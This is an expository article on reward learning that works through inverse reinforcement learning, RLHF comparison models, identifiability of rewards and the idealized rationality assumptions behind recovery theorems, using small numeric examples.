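# Idealizing assumptions in proofs that human values can be learned

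## What a recovery theorem claims

In reward learning, a branch of machine learning, a program infers what people want from what they do or from which of two things they say they prefer. It fits a *reward function* to these observations, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the person wants more. Economists draw similar inferences under the name of revealed preference. AI researchers took up the problem largely because they often cannot write by hand a reward function that produces the behaviour they want.

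Several theorems establish that a program that infers a person's reward function from observations will, given enough observations of the right kind, recover that function or one that serves as well. Each of these recovery theorems rests on assumptions about the person, the observations and the program. Some of the assumptions are plainly untrue of people, so it is unclear how much the theorems establish about learning human values.

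### Rewards, returns and policies

Suppose a woman is always in one of two *states*, at home or in the park. Each hour she has two *actions*, to stay or to walk. The *transition function* gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. Here, walking always takes her to the other place, and staying always leaves her where she is. Her *reward* is 1 for every hour that ends in the park and 0 for every hour that ends at home. A *discount factor*, say 0.9, gives each hour's reward 0.9 times the weight of the previous hour's.

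The *return* is the sum of all these discounted rewards over an endless run of hours. With $\gamma$ for the discount factor and $R$ for the reward of moving from state $s_t$ to state $s_{t+1}$ by action $a_t$, it is

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Suppose she starts at home. The policy of walking to the park and staying there has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Walking back and forth every hour has a return of about 5.3, and never leaving home has a return of 0. The *policy ordering* ranks all possible policies by expected return.

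Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for a policy with a high return. Reward learning instead infers the reward, using two main sources of evidence.

### Evidence from behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the learner observes behaviour and infers the reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives the most basic version of the problem: the learner knows the environment, sees the agent's optimal policy, and has to find the reward that makes that policy optimal. Amin and Singh concede that seeing the whole policy is often unrealistic. A real observer usually sees only what someone did in the situations that came up.

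How closely the inferred reward must match the real one depends on its use. An engineer who only wants a robot to copy a skilled driver can accept a reward unrelated to the driver's motives, as long as the robot copies the driver well. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) distinguish this use from finding out what the person actually wants, and they write mainly about the second.

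Behaviour reveals nothing about wants until the learner assumes some connection between the two. This assumed rule is the *behavioural model*. The simplest one has the person always acting optimally. Since people make mistakes, many algorithms use *Boltzmann rationality* instead, under which better actions are more likely but every action has some chance:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a'))}.$$

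Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterward. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly choices favor higher-value actions. For the woman at home, walking to the park now has a value of 10, and staying one more hour before walking has a value of 9. With $\beta = 1$, she walks now with probability 0.73. With $\beta = 5$, that probability is above 0.99, and with $\beta$ near zero it is close to 0.5.

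### Evidence from comparisons

The second source is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train chatbots. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences between outputs and use them to train a *reward model*, which scores outputs in place of the human. Finally, they optimize the language model to score well. Training now includes more stages, but RLHF remains the main method for the stage that fits a model to human preferences.

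The vocabulary carries over with little change. The prompt is the state, the response is the action, and the language model is the policy. Many treatments drop transitions altogether and take each prompt as a separate problem, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain in a survey for statisticians. The behavioural model is usually the *Bradley–Terry model*. For a prompt $x$ and responses $A$ and $B$,

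$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{\exp(r(x,A))}{\exp(r(x,A)) + \exp(r(x,B))} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r(x,A) - r(x,B)))}.$$

If evaluators prefer $A$ to $B$ 73% of the time, inverting the formula gives a difference in reward of log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. The rewards could be 3 and 2, or 8 and 7, because adding 5 to both changes neither the difference nor the 73%. Comparisons therefore give information only about differences in reward, however many are collected.

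With two options, the Boltzmann and Bradley–Terry formulas give the same curve, which is why 73% appeared twice. But the Boltzmann formula covers the whole discounted future, assuming the person will act optimally from then on, while the Bradley–Terry formula covers only the two responses on the screen.

In both settings the learner typically picks the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) presents both versions. For comparisons, the learner maximizes the average log-probability of the stated preferences. For demonstrations, it maximizes the average log-probability of the observed actions under the policy that the reward would produce. In general, the comparison version has no unique best reward function unless someone fixes the reward of a reference action beforehand,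 which amounts to choosing between "3 and 2" and "8 and 7" by convention.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

"The reward can be learned" may mean any of four things.

A reward is *identifiable* if only one reward function, or one class of equivalent ones, fits the exact probability of every choice in the dataset's design. Knowing those probabilities exactly would take unlimited data, so identifiability alone implies nothing about an estimate from a real sample.

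*Consistency* is the claim that an actual estimate approaches the true reward as the sample grows.

A *sample complexity* result states how fast the error shrinks as data grows. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove such a bound for comparison data. Their error shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons and $d$ is the number of features that make up the reward, so halving the error takes four times the data. The constant in front grows exponentially with the permitted range of rewards, because large gaps in reward are hard to measure from comparisons. If $A$ beats $B$ by 10 units of reward, evaluators pick $B$ about once in 22,000 tries, so a few thousand comparisons will rarely show whether the gap is 10 or 15.

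*Low regret* is the claim that acting on the learned reward instead of the true one loses little true reward. This is the claim that matters to anyone who intends to train a system on the learned reward.

Zhu and colleagues use a small example to show why low regret does not follow from the other claims. It has four options built from two ingredients, a bad one worth −1 and a mildly good one worth 0.1. Option A contains both, B only the bad one, C neither, and D only the good one, so the true rewards are −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1, and D is best. Suppose all but one of the $n$ comparisons are between A and B, and the last is between B and C.

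The comparisons of A with B bear only on the good ingredient, so the learner's only evidence about the bad ingredient is the single comparison of B with C. C's true reward is higher by 1, so B wins that comparison 27% of the time. When B wins, maximum likelihood gives the bad ingredient a positive value, which puts A above D and B above C. The learner then chooses A or B and loses at least 1 unit of true reward. Further comparisons would not help, because they would all be between A and B. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss stays at 0.1 or more for every $n$ greater than 1.

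The reward in this example is identifiable, since exact win rates for the two pairs would fix the value of both ingredients. The convergence bound also holds, but it weights errors by how often each ingredient appears in the data. The bad ingredient appears in only one of $n$ comparisons, so it gets a weight of $1/n$. However large the error on that ingredient is, it need not shrink, because its contribution to the weighted error still goes to zero as $n$ grows. Zhu and colleagues fix this with a "pessimistic" learner that lowers its estimates for options that rarely appear in the data. Under a coverage condition, this learner's loss does shrink as $n$ grows.

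A learned reward can also do well on the usual test, the share of test pairs it orders correctly, and still be disastrous to act on. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) uses this measure, and it separates the question of whether unlimited data would lead to a good target from the question of how quickly finite data get there. If a reward model ranks 1,000 responses perfectly except that it places the worst one at the top, it orders 99.8% of all pairs correctly, but a policy that picks the highest-scoring response will deliver the worst one every time.

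Conversely, a learner may never identify the reward and lose nothing by it. If the only goal is an optimal policy, any reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one will do, as Skalse and Abate point out. In the example, a learner can get the woman to the park without knowing whether an hour there is worth 1 or 2.

### The general form, and what makes an assumption idealizing

Skalse and Abate model the problem with a true reward function $R^*$ and a data source $f$, which turns $R^*$ into something observable, such as a policy or a set of choice probabilities. The learner sees $f(R^*)$ and, in the limit of unlimited data, settles on some reward function $R_H$ for which $f(R_H) = f(R^*)$. If two reward functions produce the same data, the learner may end up with either of them, so the conclusion always concerns a class of reward functions that depends on $f$.

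Amin and Singh build this into their definition of success, which requires the learner to output a reward function that leads to the same optimal behaviour as the true one in every environment. They make one exception, for a person whose true reward is the same everywhere. Such a person is indifferent to everything and may still act in ways that look purposeful, so no method could be sure of detecting the case. A decade later, *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) still first works out which rewards give the same comparison data and then examines which guarantees hold despite that ambiguity.

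A recovery theorem has roughly this form: Suppose the person chooses according to a certain rule, the data arrive in a certain way, and the learner can represent the true reward and fits a reward to the data by a certain method. Then, with high probability, the learned reward is close to some member of the true reward's class, or a policy trained on it has low regret.

Some assumptions in a recovery theorem matter more than others. Skalse and Abate assume that the person can reach every state of the environment, but they call this mainly a convenience, because any unreachable states can be deleted. The proof does need a behavioural model, an assumption about how preferences give rise to behaviour, because without one any behaviour is compatible with any preferences. Yet Skalse and Abate think that a complete model would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural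 psychology, and that nobody will realistically produce one free of all error.

An assumption like this is *idealizing*, meaning that researchers know it is false of people but keep it because the proof needs it. This is not necessarily a problem. Physicists assume frictionless planes and get useful answers, because a little friction changes the answer only a little. The dispute over idealized models of human choice is largely about whether a small error about how people choose can produce a large error about what they want.

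### One theorem's assumptions, listed

It helps to look at a real list. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, study RLHF with noise added to the reward learning, so that nobody can reliably tell from the result whether a given user's record was in the data. They number their assumptions:

1. Independent preference data. The prompts are independent draws from one distribution, a fixed reference model produces both responses independently, and the preferred response emerges according to the Bradley–Terry formula.
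2. Linear realizability. The true reward is exactly a weighted sum of features that the learner already has, and the features are bounded in size.
3. Non-degenerate features. The differences between compared responses vary in every direction of the feature space. (The four-option example breaks this condition, since the share of the data that bears on the bad ingredient shrinks to nothing.)
4. Coverage. No policy under consideration produces any response more than $C$ times as often as the reference model does, for some constant $C$.

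From these they derive a bound on regret, which they measure with a penalty for straying from the reference model. With high probability, and up to logarithmic factors, the regret is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\eta d}{n} + \frac{\eta d}{n^2 \varepsilon^2},$$

where $\eta$ sets how far the policy may move from the reference model and $\varepsilon$ is the privacy budget, a smaller budget meaning more noise. The second term is the price of privacy. Without it the result is an ordinary recovery theorem of the strongest kind, one about low regret at a stated speed.

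Cho and Sun defend each assumption, mostly by appealing to engineering practice or the habits of the field. For linear realizability, they note that developers often freeze a pretrained model and train only a light scoring layer on top, and that other theorists make the same assumption. These are good reasons to study linear reward models, but they give less support to the claim that what evaluators want is linear in the pretrained model's features.

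The list describes human evaluators only at the end of its first assumption, in the Bradley–Terry formula. Under this formula, all evaluators share a single true reward $r^*$, which does not change during labelling. Because $r^*$ depends only on the prompt and the response, evaluators must respond to everything in the response, including the parts they could not check. Their mistakes must also follow the logistic curve. Cho and Sun defend the first assumption on the ground that it matches a common RLHF pipeline, in which developers sample prompts, generate responses from a fixed model and then collect preferences. This supports the assumption about sampling, but their only support for the claim about how people choose is that the Bradley–Terry model is conventional.

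## Uniqueness: which reward the data can single out

Even if the behavioural model is exactly right and the data are unlimited, many reward functions may fit everything the learner has seen. Ng and Russell pointed this out in 2000, in the paper that introduced inverse reinforcement learning, and anyone proving a recovery theorem since then has had to specify which of those rewards the learner should recover.

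### Optimal behaviour fits too many rewards

Ng and Russell considered a person who always acts optimally. If her reward is the same everywhere, every policy earns the same return and is therefore optimal, including the one the learner observes. This means a constant reward fits any behaviour. For example, a woman who walks to the park and stays there may love the park or be indifferent to everything.

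They also described the full set of rewards that fit. In the form in which Amin and Singh restate the result, the reward is a list $R$ with one number per state, and a policy $\pi$ is optimal exactly when every action $a$ satisfies

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

$P_\pi$ is the table of transition probabilities under the policy, $P_a$ is the table for someone who always takes action $a$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Multiplying $R$ by the inverse matrix gives the long-run return from each state. The inequality requires that, in every state, following the policy lead to a next state at least as valuable on average as taking $a$ would. If $R$ is zero, the left side is zero, so every policy satisfies the inequality.

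Excluding constant rewards does not help much. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that when each state has a single best action, the learner can assign any positive reward to that action and zero to every other action. This reward fits the person's behavior perfectly, but only by assuming that she wants to do whatever she does.

More ordinary rewards can be just as hard to tell apart. Suppose the woman chooses every morning between the park, a café and staying at home, and always picks the park. The three options might be worth 1, 0.8 and 0 to her, or 1, 0 and 0.8. The park is optimal in both cases, so if it closes, the learner can't tell whether she would rather go to the café or stay at home.

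Even when several rewards fit the behaviour, an algorithm has to output one, so its designers have to give it a rule for choosing. Ng and Russell's rule was to pick the reward that best separates the observed policy from other policies. Amin and Singh call such rules heuristics because the rules select one explanation over another that also fits the behaviour.

### Rewards that rank policies alike

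Some of the remaining rewards differ only on paper. Three operations change a reward function without changing which policies are better than which.

*Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive constant $c$, so $R_2 = c\,R_1$. Amin and Singh compare it to counting in cents instead of dollars.

*Potential shaping* assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and sets

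$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The person receives the discounted potential of a state when she enters it and pays the potential back when she moves on. Over an endless run of steps these additions cancel in pairs, and only the first payment is left:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Every policy that starts in $s_0$ therefore gains or loses the same amount, and the ranking stays as it was.

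In the earlier example, the woman with two places gets a reward of 1 for every hour that ends in the park, with a discount factor of 0.9. If the park has a potential of 10 and home has a potential of 0, her shaped reward is 1 + 9 = 10 for walking to the park, 1 + 9 − 10 = 0 for staying there and −10 for walking home. Every policy still has the same return from home. A woman with the original reward enjoys each hour in the park, while a woman with the shaped reward loves arriving, hates leaving and gets nothing out of being there. Under any of the usual behavioural models, both would move between home and the park in the same way.

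*Next-state redistribution*, which Skalse and Abate write as S′-redistribution, moves reward among the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. With $\tau(s,a)$ for the distribution of next states,

$$\mathbb{E}_{S' \sim \tau(s,a)}\big[R_1(s,a,S')\big] = \mathbb{E}_{S' \sim \tau(s,a)}\big[R_2(s,a,S')\big]$$

for every state and action. Say a bus goes to the park or to a lake with equal probability, and passengers find out only on arrival. A reward of 1 for either destination averages 1, and so does a reward of 5 for the park and −3 for the lake, so both give her the same reason to board. Redistribution can also change the reward for a transition that never happens to any number at all.

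Skalse and Abate prove that, for a given environment and discount factor, two reward functions have the same policy ordering if and only if some combination of scaling, shaping and redistribution turns one into the other.

### Why noisy choices reveal more

One might expect a person who makes mistakes to be harder to read than one who never does. In these models it is the other way round. Under Boltzmann rationality, the ratio of two choice probabilities depends on the difference in value:

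$$\log \frac{P(a \mid s)}{P(b \mid s)} = \beta\,\big(Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,b)\big).$$

An optimal person's choices show only which option is best, whereas a Boltzmann-rational person's choices also show how much worse the others are, because she picks an option less often the lower its reward. With $\beta = 1$ and rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, the woman goes to the park on 46% of mornings and to the café on 37%, and stays at home on 17%. If the rewards for the café and home are swapped, she goes to the café on 17% of mornings and stays at home on 37%. Even the constant reward, which optimal behaviour could never exclude, can now be tested, because it predicts that she chooses all three equally often.

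Skalse and Abate work out exactly how much of the reward each behavioural model leaves undetermined. Boltzmann-rational behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping and next-state redistribution. This includes the reward's scale if the learner knows $\beta$, because doubling every reward would make the person's choices more consistent.

Skalse and Abate get the same answer for *maximum causal entropy* behaviour, another common model, in which the person maximizes her expected return plus a bonus for keeping her choices random. Her choice probabilities again follow an exponential formula, but the values in it account for her own future randomness. They give the example of a traveller who prefers a direct train to a slightly faster route with several connections, because she might miss one.

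Since shaping and redistribution do not change how policies are ranked, either kind of noisy behaviour determines that ranking completely. Optimal behaviour determines only which policies are optimal, and only if the person sometimes takes every action that is tied for best. Except in an environment with one state and two actions, there are always rewards that have the same optimal policies but rank the other policies differently.

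Cao and colleagues explain the leftover ambiguity by counting. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward that depends on state and action has $nk$ unknown numbers. The policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent ones, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. This leaves $n$ numbers free, one for each state, and Cao and colleagues identify them as the values of the states. For any list of values $v(s)$ that one cares to write down, the reward

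$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s') + v(s)$$

produces the observed policy $\pi$ in a person whose bonus for randomness has weight $\lambda$. So the learner can find out how much she prefers one action to another, but not how much of the preference is for what she gets now and how much is for what comes later. The result does not depend on having finitely many states. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to general state and action spaces, where rewards may also differ on events of probability zero.

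The noisy models identify more than the optimal one partly because they assume more. Noise helps only because the behavioural model ties how often a person makes a mistake to how much reward the mistake loses. If the woman goes to the café out of habit, the learner will treat the habit as a measure of how much she likes the café.

### A distance between reward functions

A learner rarely gets the ordering of policies exactly right, so it helps to measure how wrong its reward is. Ordinary distance between the learned and true rewards, treated as lists of numbers, doesn't work because it doesn't track how they rank policies. Multiplying a reward by a hundred moves it far from the original but leaves the ranking unchanged, while flipping the sign of a tiny reward barely moves it but reverses the ranking.

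Skalse and Abate propose a family of distances between reward functions called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison). The standard version first removes the effects of shaping and redistribution by replacing each reward function with the shortest one (in Euclidean length) that these operations can reach from it. It then divides each result by its length to remove the scale, and takes half the Euclidean distance between the two. The distance is 0 exactly when the two reward functions order policies the same way, and it reaches its maximum of 1 when one ordering is the reverse of the other.

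For the woman's choice among three outings, the first step subtracts the average reward. Rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0 become 0.4, 0.2 and −0.6, and rewards of 1, 0 and 0.8 become 0.4, −0.6 and 0.2. After each set is divided by its length, the distance between them is about 0.76. An optimal person would act identically under both, so optimal behaviour can fail to distinguish rewards that are this far apart.

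Skalse and Abate prove that a STARC distance bounds worst-case regret from above and below, up to constant factors, when regret is measured as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies. A small distance therefore guarantees low regret, and a large one means that some choice based on the learned reward would have high regret. Under either noisy model with unlimited data, the distance between the learned and true rewards is 0. Skalse and Abate describe the remaining ambiguity as unproblematic, as long as the learned reward is used only in the environment where it was learned.

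### A new environment or a new discount

The learned reward often has to apply outside that environment. Cao and colleagues stress that knowing the specific reward matters for predicting what people will do after their circumstances change.

Skalse and Abate show that if the transition probabilities in the new environment differ from the old ones even slightly, and even in a single state, then any behaviour the learner might have observed fits pairs of rewards whose STARC distance in the new environment is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1. The same holds if the discount factor changes, provided that actions affect what happens next. Both results cover all three standard behavioural models, and both rule out any guarantee, even about the optimal policies.

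A small example illustrates the discount result. A person can take a reward of 1 now, or wait one step and receive 1.05. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is worth 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945, so taking the 1 is optimal.

Suppose this reward is shaped with a potential of 10 on the waiting state and 0 everywhere else. Choosing to wait now gives an immediate reward of 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the later payment becomes 1.05 − 10 = −8.95. At the old discount factor, the value of waiting is still 9 − 0.9 × 8.95 = 0.945. No amount of data from this environment could show the learner that it has the wrong reward.

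Suppose the discount factor drops to 0.89. Under the true reward, waiting is now worth 0.89 × 1.05 = 0.9345, even less attractive than before. Under the learned reward, waiting is worth 9 − 0.89 × 8.95 = 1.0345, so a policy trained on that reward will wait.

The loss here is only 0.0655, but the data don't fix the potential at 10. If the later payment is 0, so that waiting is worthless, and the potential is 200, the learned reward still fits the data perfectly at a discount factor of 0.9. At 0.89, however, waiting has a value of 2 under the learned reward, so the policy waits and gives up all the available reward.

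Changes in the dynamics cause problems because rewards that differ only by redistribution can have the same average under the old dynamics and different averages under the new ones. Skalse and Abate imagine an agent on a slippery grid, where an attempt to go right ends one square to the right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work similarly. For example, suppose one reward gives 3 for landing directly to the right, −3 for landing directly to the left and 0 otherwise. Another gives −3 for landing directly to the right and 3 for each of the two right-hand diagonals, with all signs reversed on the left. Both average 1 for trying to go right, −1 for trying to go left and 0 for trying to go up or down, so they produce identical behaviour. If the grid stops being slippery, the first gives 3 for every step to the right and the second gives −3.

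These worst-case theorems show that a disastrous reward fits the data, but not that a sensible algorithm would choose it. In the waiting example, the potential has to exceed 6.55 before a move from 0.9 to 0.89 reverses the decision, and no real payment is larger than 1.05. An algorithm that prefers small rewards would be unlikely to choose a reward with such a large potential. But the potential needed gets smaller as the environments become more different, and for a move from 0.9 to 0.8, a potential just above 1.6 is enough. A preference for small rewards is also an assumption about the person, and her behaviour in the first environment gives no evidence for it.

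### The econometricians' version

Economists reached a similar conclusion earlier, in models of *dynamic discrete choice*, which they use to infer preferences from sequences of decisions such as when to trade in a car. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields and finds much the same mathematics in them. The economists' decision maker always acts optimally, but her reward for each action includes a random component that she knows and the economist does not, such as being in a hurry that day. If these components follow an extreme-value distribution, her choices follow the same formula as under maximum causal entropy. Her choices look random to the economist because these components are hidden, whereas the machine-learning model assumes she has a taste for randomness.

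Rust showed in 1994 that choices alone do not identify the rewards (economists call them utilities) in such a model. Magnac and Thesmar showed in 2002 that an economist has to first fix the discount factor, the distribution of the random components, and the utility of one reference action. Choices then identify the remaining utilities. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits Magnac and Thesmar, along with Cao and colleagues, with the general result that rewards on states and actions are identifiable only up to shaping, however rich the data.

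The count above left one free number for each state. The reference utility fixes the reward of one action in each state, which supplies the missing equations and makes the answer unique, though not necessarily right. Suppose an economist takes "stay" as the woman's reference action and sets its utility to zero both at home and in the park. The only reward that fits is the odd one from before, with 10 for arriving at the park, −10 for leaving and nothing for being there.

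At a discount factor of 0.9 this makes no difference to any prediction. But if she becomes less patient and her discount factor falls to 0.5, going to the park and staying is worth only 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 to her, so an entrance fee of 5 would keep her away. Under the economist's reward the visit is still worth 10, so the economist predicts that she will pay.

Economists want utilities largely to make such predictions, which Rawat and Rust regard as the main attraction of the approach. They give the example of a 2022 study by Gillingham and colleagues, who estimated Danish drivers' preferences to predict the effect of lower taxes on new cars. The tax had hardly varied, so the effect could not be read directly from past data. But a prediction like that depends on whatever the economist fixed at the start.

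### Ways to narrow the choice

A learner can shrink the ambiguity by getting different data or by assuming more about the reward.

Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to an added constant. They assume that the person follows the maximum causal entropy model and has the same reward in both cases, and that the learner knows the discount factors and dynamics.

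In the waiting example, let waiting pay $a$ at once and $b$ later, let taking the money now pay $t$, and let no further payments follow. From behaviour at a discount factor of 0.9, the learner finds that $a + 0.9b - t = -0.055$, and from behaviour at 0.89, that $a + 0.89b - t = -0.0655$. Subtracting gives $0.01b = 0.0105$, so $b$ is 1.05 and $a$ is 1 less than $t$. This rules out the phantom payments of 9 and −8.95.

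In practice, the two settings must differ by much more than this, because dividing by 0.01 multiplies any error in the measured differences by a hundred. With $\beta = 1$, the person waits 48.6% of the time at the first discount factor and 48.4% at the second, and the calculation depends on distinguishing these two rates. It is also unclear how to get a person to adopt a second discount factor, so different environments are the more realistic source of data.

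Amin and Singh let an experimenter choose the environments. They call the ambiguity between a reward and its rescaled or shifted versions *representational*, and set it aside by rescaling every reward to run from 0 to 1, so that (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). They call the remaining ambiguity *experimental*, because a better experiment could remove it. They prove that an experimenter who can impose any transition probabilities on a fixed set of states and actions can remove all experimental ambiguity with only a logarithmic number of experiments. The exception is again the person who is indifferent to everything.

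Each experiment can halve the range of values an outcome might have, which is why so few can be enough. Suppose the park is worth 1 to the woman and home is worth 0, and she chooses between the café and a ticket that sends her to the park with probability 0.5 and otherwise keeps her at home. If she picks the café, it is worth at least 0.5 to her, and the next ticket can offer the park with probability 0.75. Ten such choices locate the café's value to within 0.001.

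The result requires a person who acts optimally in every environment, however strange, and whose reward depends only on the state she reaches. Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who has only a limited set of environments to choose from. Choosing the environment expected to be most informative at each step is then close to the best possible strategy.

The choice of environments can matter as much as their number. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grid worlds with the same features but different layouts. Feedback from the first yields a reward that works in both, but even unlimited feedback from the second is consistent with some rewards that fail in the first. The results differ because the two layouts allow different trade-offs.

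Uncertainty about the facts can also reveal how a person makes a trade-off. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies people who make a single yes-or-no decision without knowing which answer is correct. Its running example is an emergency-room doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. If a needless treatment has a loss of $c$ and a missed heart attack has a loss of $1 - c$, the doctor should treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least $c$. A doctor whose threshold is 20% therefore regards a missed heart attack as four times as bad as a needless treatment.

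The learner can find this threshold only if some patients fall near it. When every test result is conclusive, all doctors treat the same patients however they weigh the two mistakes, and Laidlaw and Russell prove that $c$ cannot then be identified. Otherwise, the number of decisions needed is proportional to $1/(p_c\,\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error and $p_c$ measures how common cases near the threshold are, so halving the error only doubles the data needed.

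They allow for some bad decision makers, such as a doctor who ignores part of the medical record, as long as the doctor does as well as possible within that limitation. If the learner does not know the limitation, the proof needs a further smoothness condition. The setting is narrow, though. Each decision stands alone, the learner knows how often each kind of case occurs and how likely each is to be a heart attack, and the learner has only one number to identify.

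The remaining route is to assume that the reward is simple. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for rewards that are sparse (zero almost everywhere) or low-rank (a few underlying patterns generate the whole table). One can also assume that reward depends only on the present state. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, noisy behaviour then determines the reward up to a constant, provided that adding a constant is the only shaping that produces another state-only reward. The two-place environment meets this condition because its actions lead to different places.

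Skalse and Abate accept that such restrictions can make transfer possible in some cases, but only if the restriction is true of the real reward and the learner keeps to it. An engineer may know that only the final position of a robot arm matters. A person, though, may well enjoy arriving somewhere more than being there, and nobody knows of a comparable restriction that holds for what people value in general.

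### When a unique reward is unnecessary

For many purposes the ambiguity doesn't matter. In what Rawat and Rust believe is the largest published application of IRL, Barnes and colleagues (2024) inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. The system recommends routes for the same kind of trip that produced the data. Two rewards that rank the available routes alike would give a driver the same recommendations.

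A similar defense applies to chatbot training. When each prompt is a separate problem with no later steps, there is no discounting to get wrong, and exact comparison probabilities determine the reward up to a constant for each prompt, which does not affect which answer is best.

However, redistribution can still arise in another way. An evaluator who approves of a piece of medical advice is presumably averaging over what might happen to someone who follows it. The reward model stores only that average, not the value of each outcome. If the treatment becomes less effective, the old score for recommending it no longer reflects what the evaluator wants, even though her values have not changed.

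When the learned reward has to apply in new environments, the practical question is whether a developer can vary the environment for a real person. Amin and Singh think experimenters often can. A psychologist can rearrange a mouse's maze, a car company can ask a driver to cross several kinds of terrain, and a developer can change the layout of a website or the set of answers on offer. But the values that people most want an AI system to respect concern things like health, work and family, and no developer can rearrange these to see what someone does.

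Hypothetical questions avoid the problem because a developer can describe any environment, but people may choose differently when they read about a situation than when they live through it. Laidlaw and Russell cite this gap as a reason to prefer observed decisions. Relying on those decisions again limits the developer to the variation that occurs in people's lives.

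## Rationality: a known link between values and behaviour

The uniqueness results all assume a known behavioural model, which describes how a person's values lead to her behaviour. The reward is then the only unknown, and the learner can infer it from what she does. If the behavioural model is also unknown, the learner has to infer both from the same data.

A person's *planner* is the rule that turns their reward function into a policy. The rationality assumption in these proofs is that the learner knows the planner, which doesn't have to be a good one. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards and a dangerous hole. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward is larger, so her behaviour gives the learner no information about the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and moves up or down, depending on which reward is larger. A learner that knows she is an optimist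 can tell from her direction which reward she prefers.

### What the usual models forbid

Most proofs assume one of three planners, and each of them rules out some behaviour.

The perfect optimality model assumes that the person always takes an action with the highest expected return available to her, so for a given reward, a single mistake contradicts the model.

Boltzmann rationality allows any mistake but fixes how likely each one is. Two mistakes that lose the same amount of value must be equally likely relative to the best action, however different the situations are.

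Under maximum causal entropy, the person also favours actions that leave her more good options later. Suppose one road leads to two equally good restaurants, and another leads to one that is just as good. A Boltzmann-rational diner takes each road half the time, because the best meals on the two roads are equally good. Under maximum causal entropy, with a weight of 1 on the randomness bonus and no discounting, she takes the first road two-thirds of the time, because having two restaurants to choose from adds log 2 to its value. A learner that wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality would conclude that the food on the first road is better.

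Under all three models, a person cannot regularly choose what she values less. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wants to quit and regrets each cigarette. Under any of the three models, her behaviour implies that she prefers smoking. The model may predict her next cigarette very well and still be wrong about what she values.

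### Many planners fit the same behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Mindermann and Armstrong analyze the case where the learner does not know the planner. They describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is her reward function and $p$ is a planner that maps any reward function to a policy. The pair is *compatible* with a policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

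These assumptions favour the learner. It knows the environment and the person's entire policy, so it can already predict everything she will do and would learn nothing from watching her for longer.

Their first theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function, some planner produces $\pi$ from that reward function. The proof is to choose the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever the reward is. So the policy alone does not rule out any reward function.

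For the woman who walks to the park and stays there, the compatible pairs include these:

| Planner | Reward | What she is like |
|---|---|---|
| Pursues her reward sensibly | 1 for each hour in the park | She likes the park |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does and always picks the worst |
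| Behaves the same way whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | She wants nothing |
| Pursues the opposite of her reward, sensibly | −1 for each hour in the park | She hates the park and is very good at ending up there |

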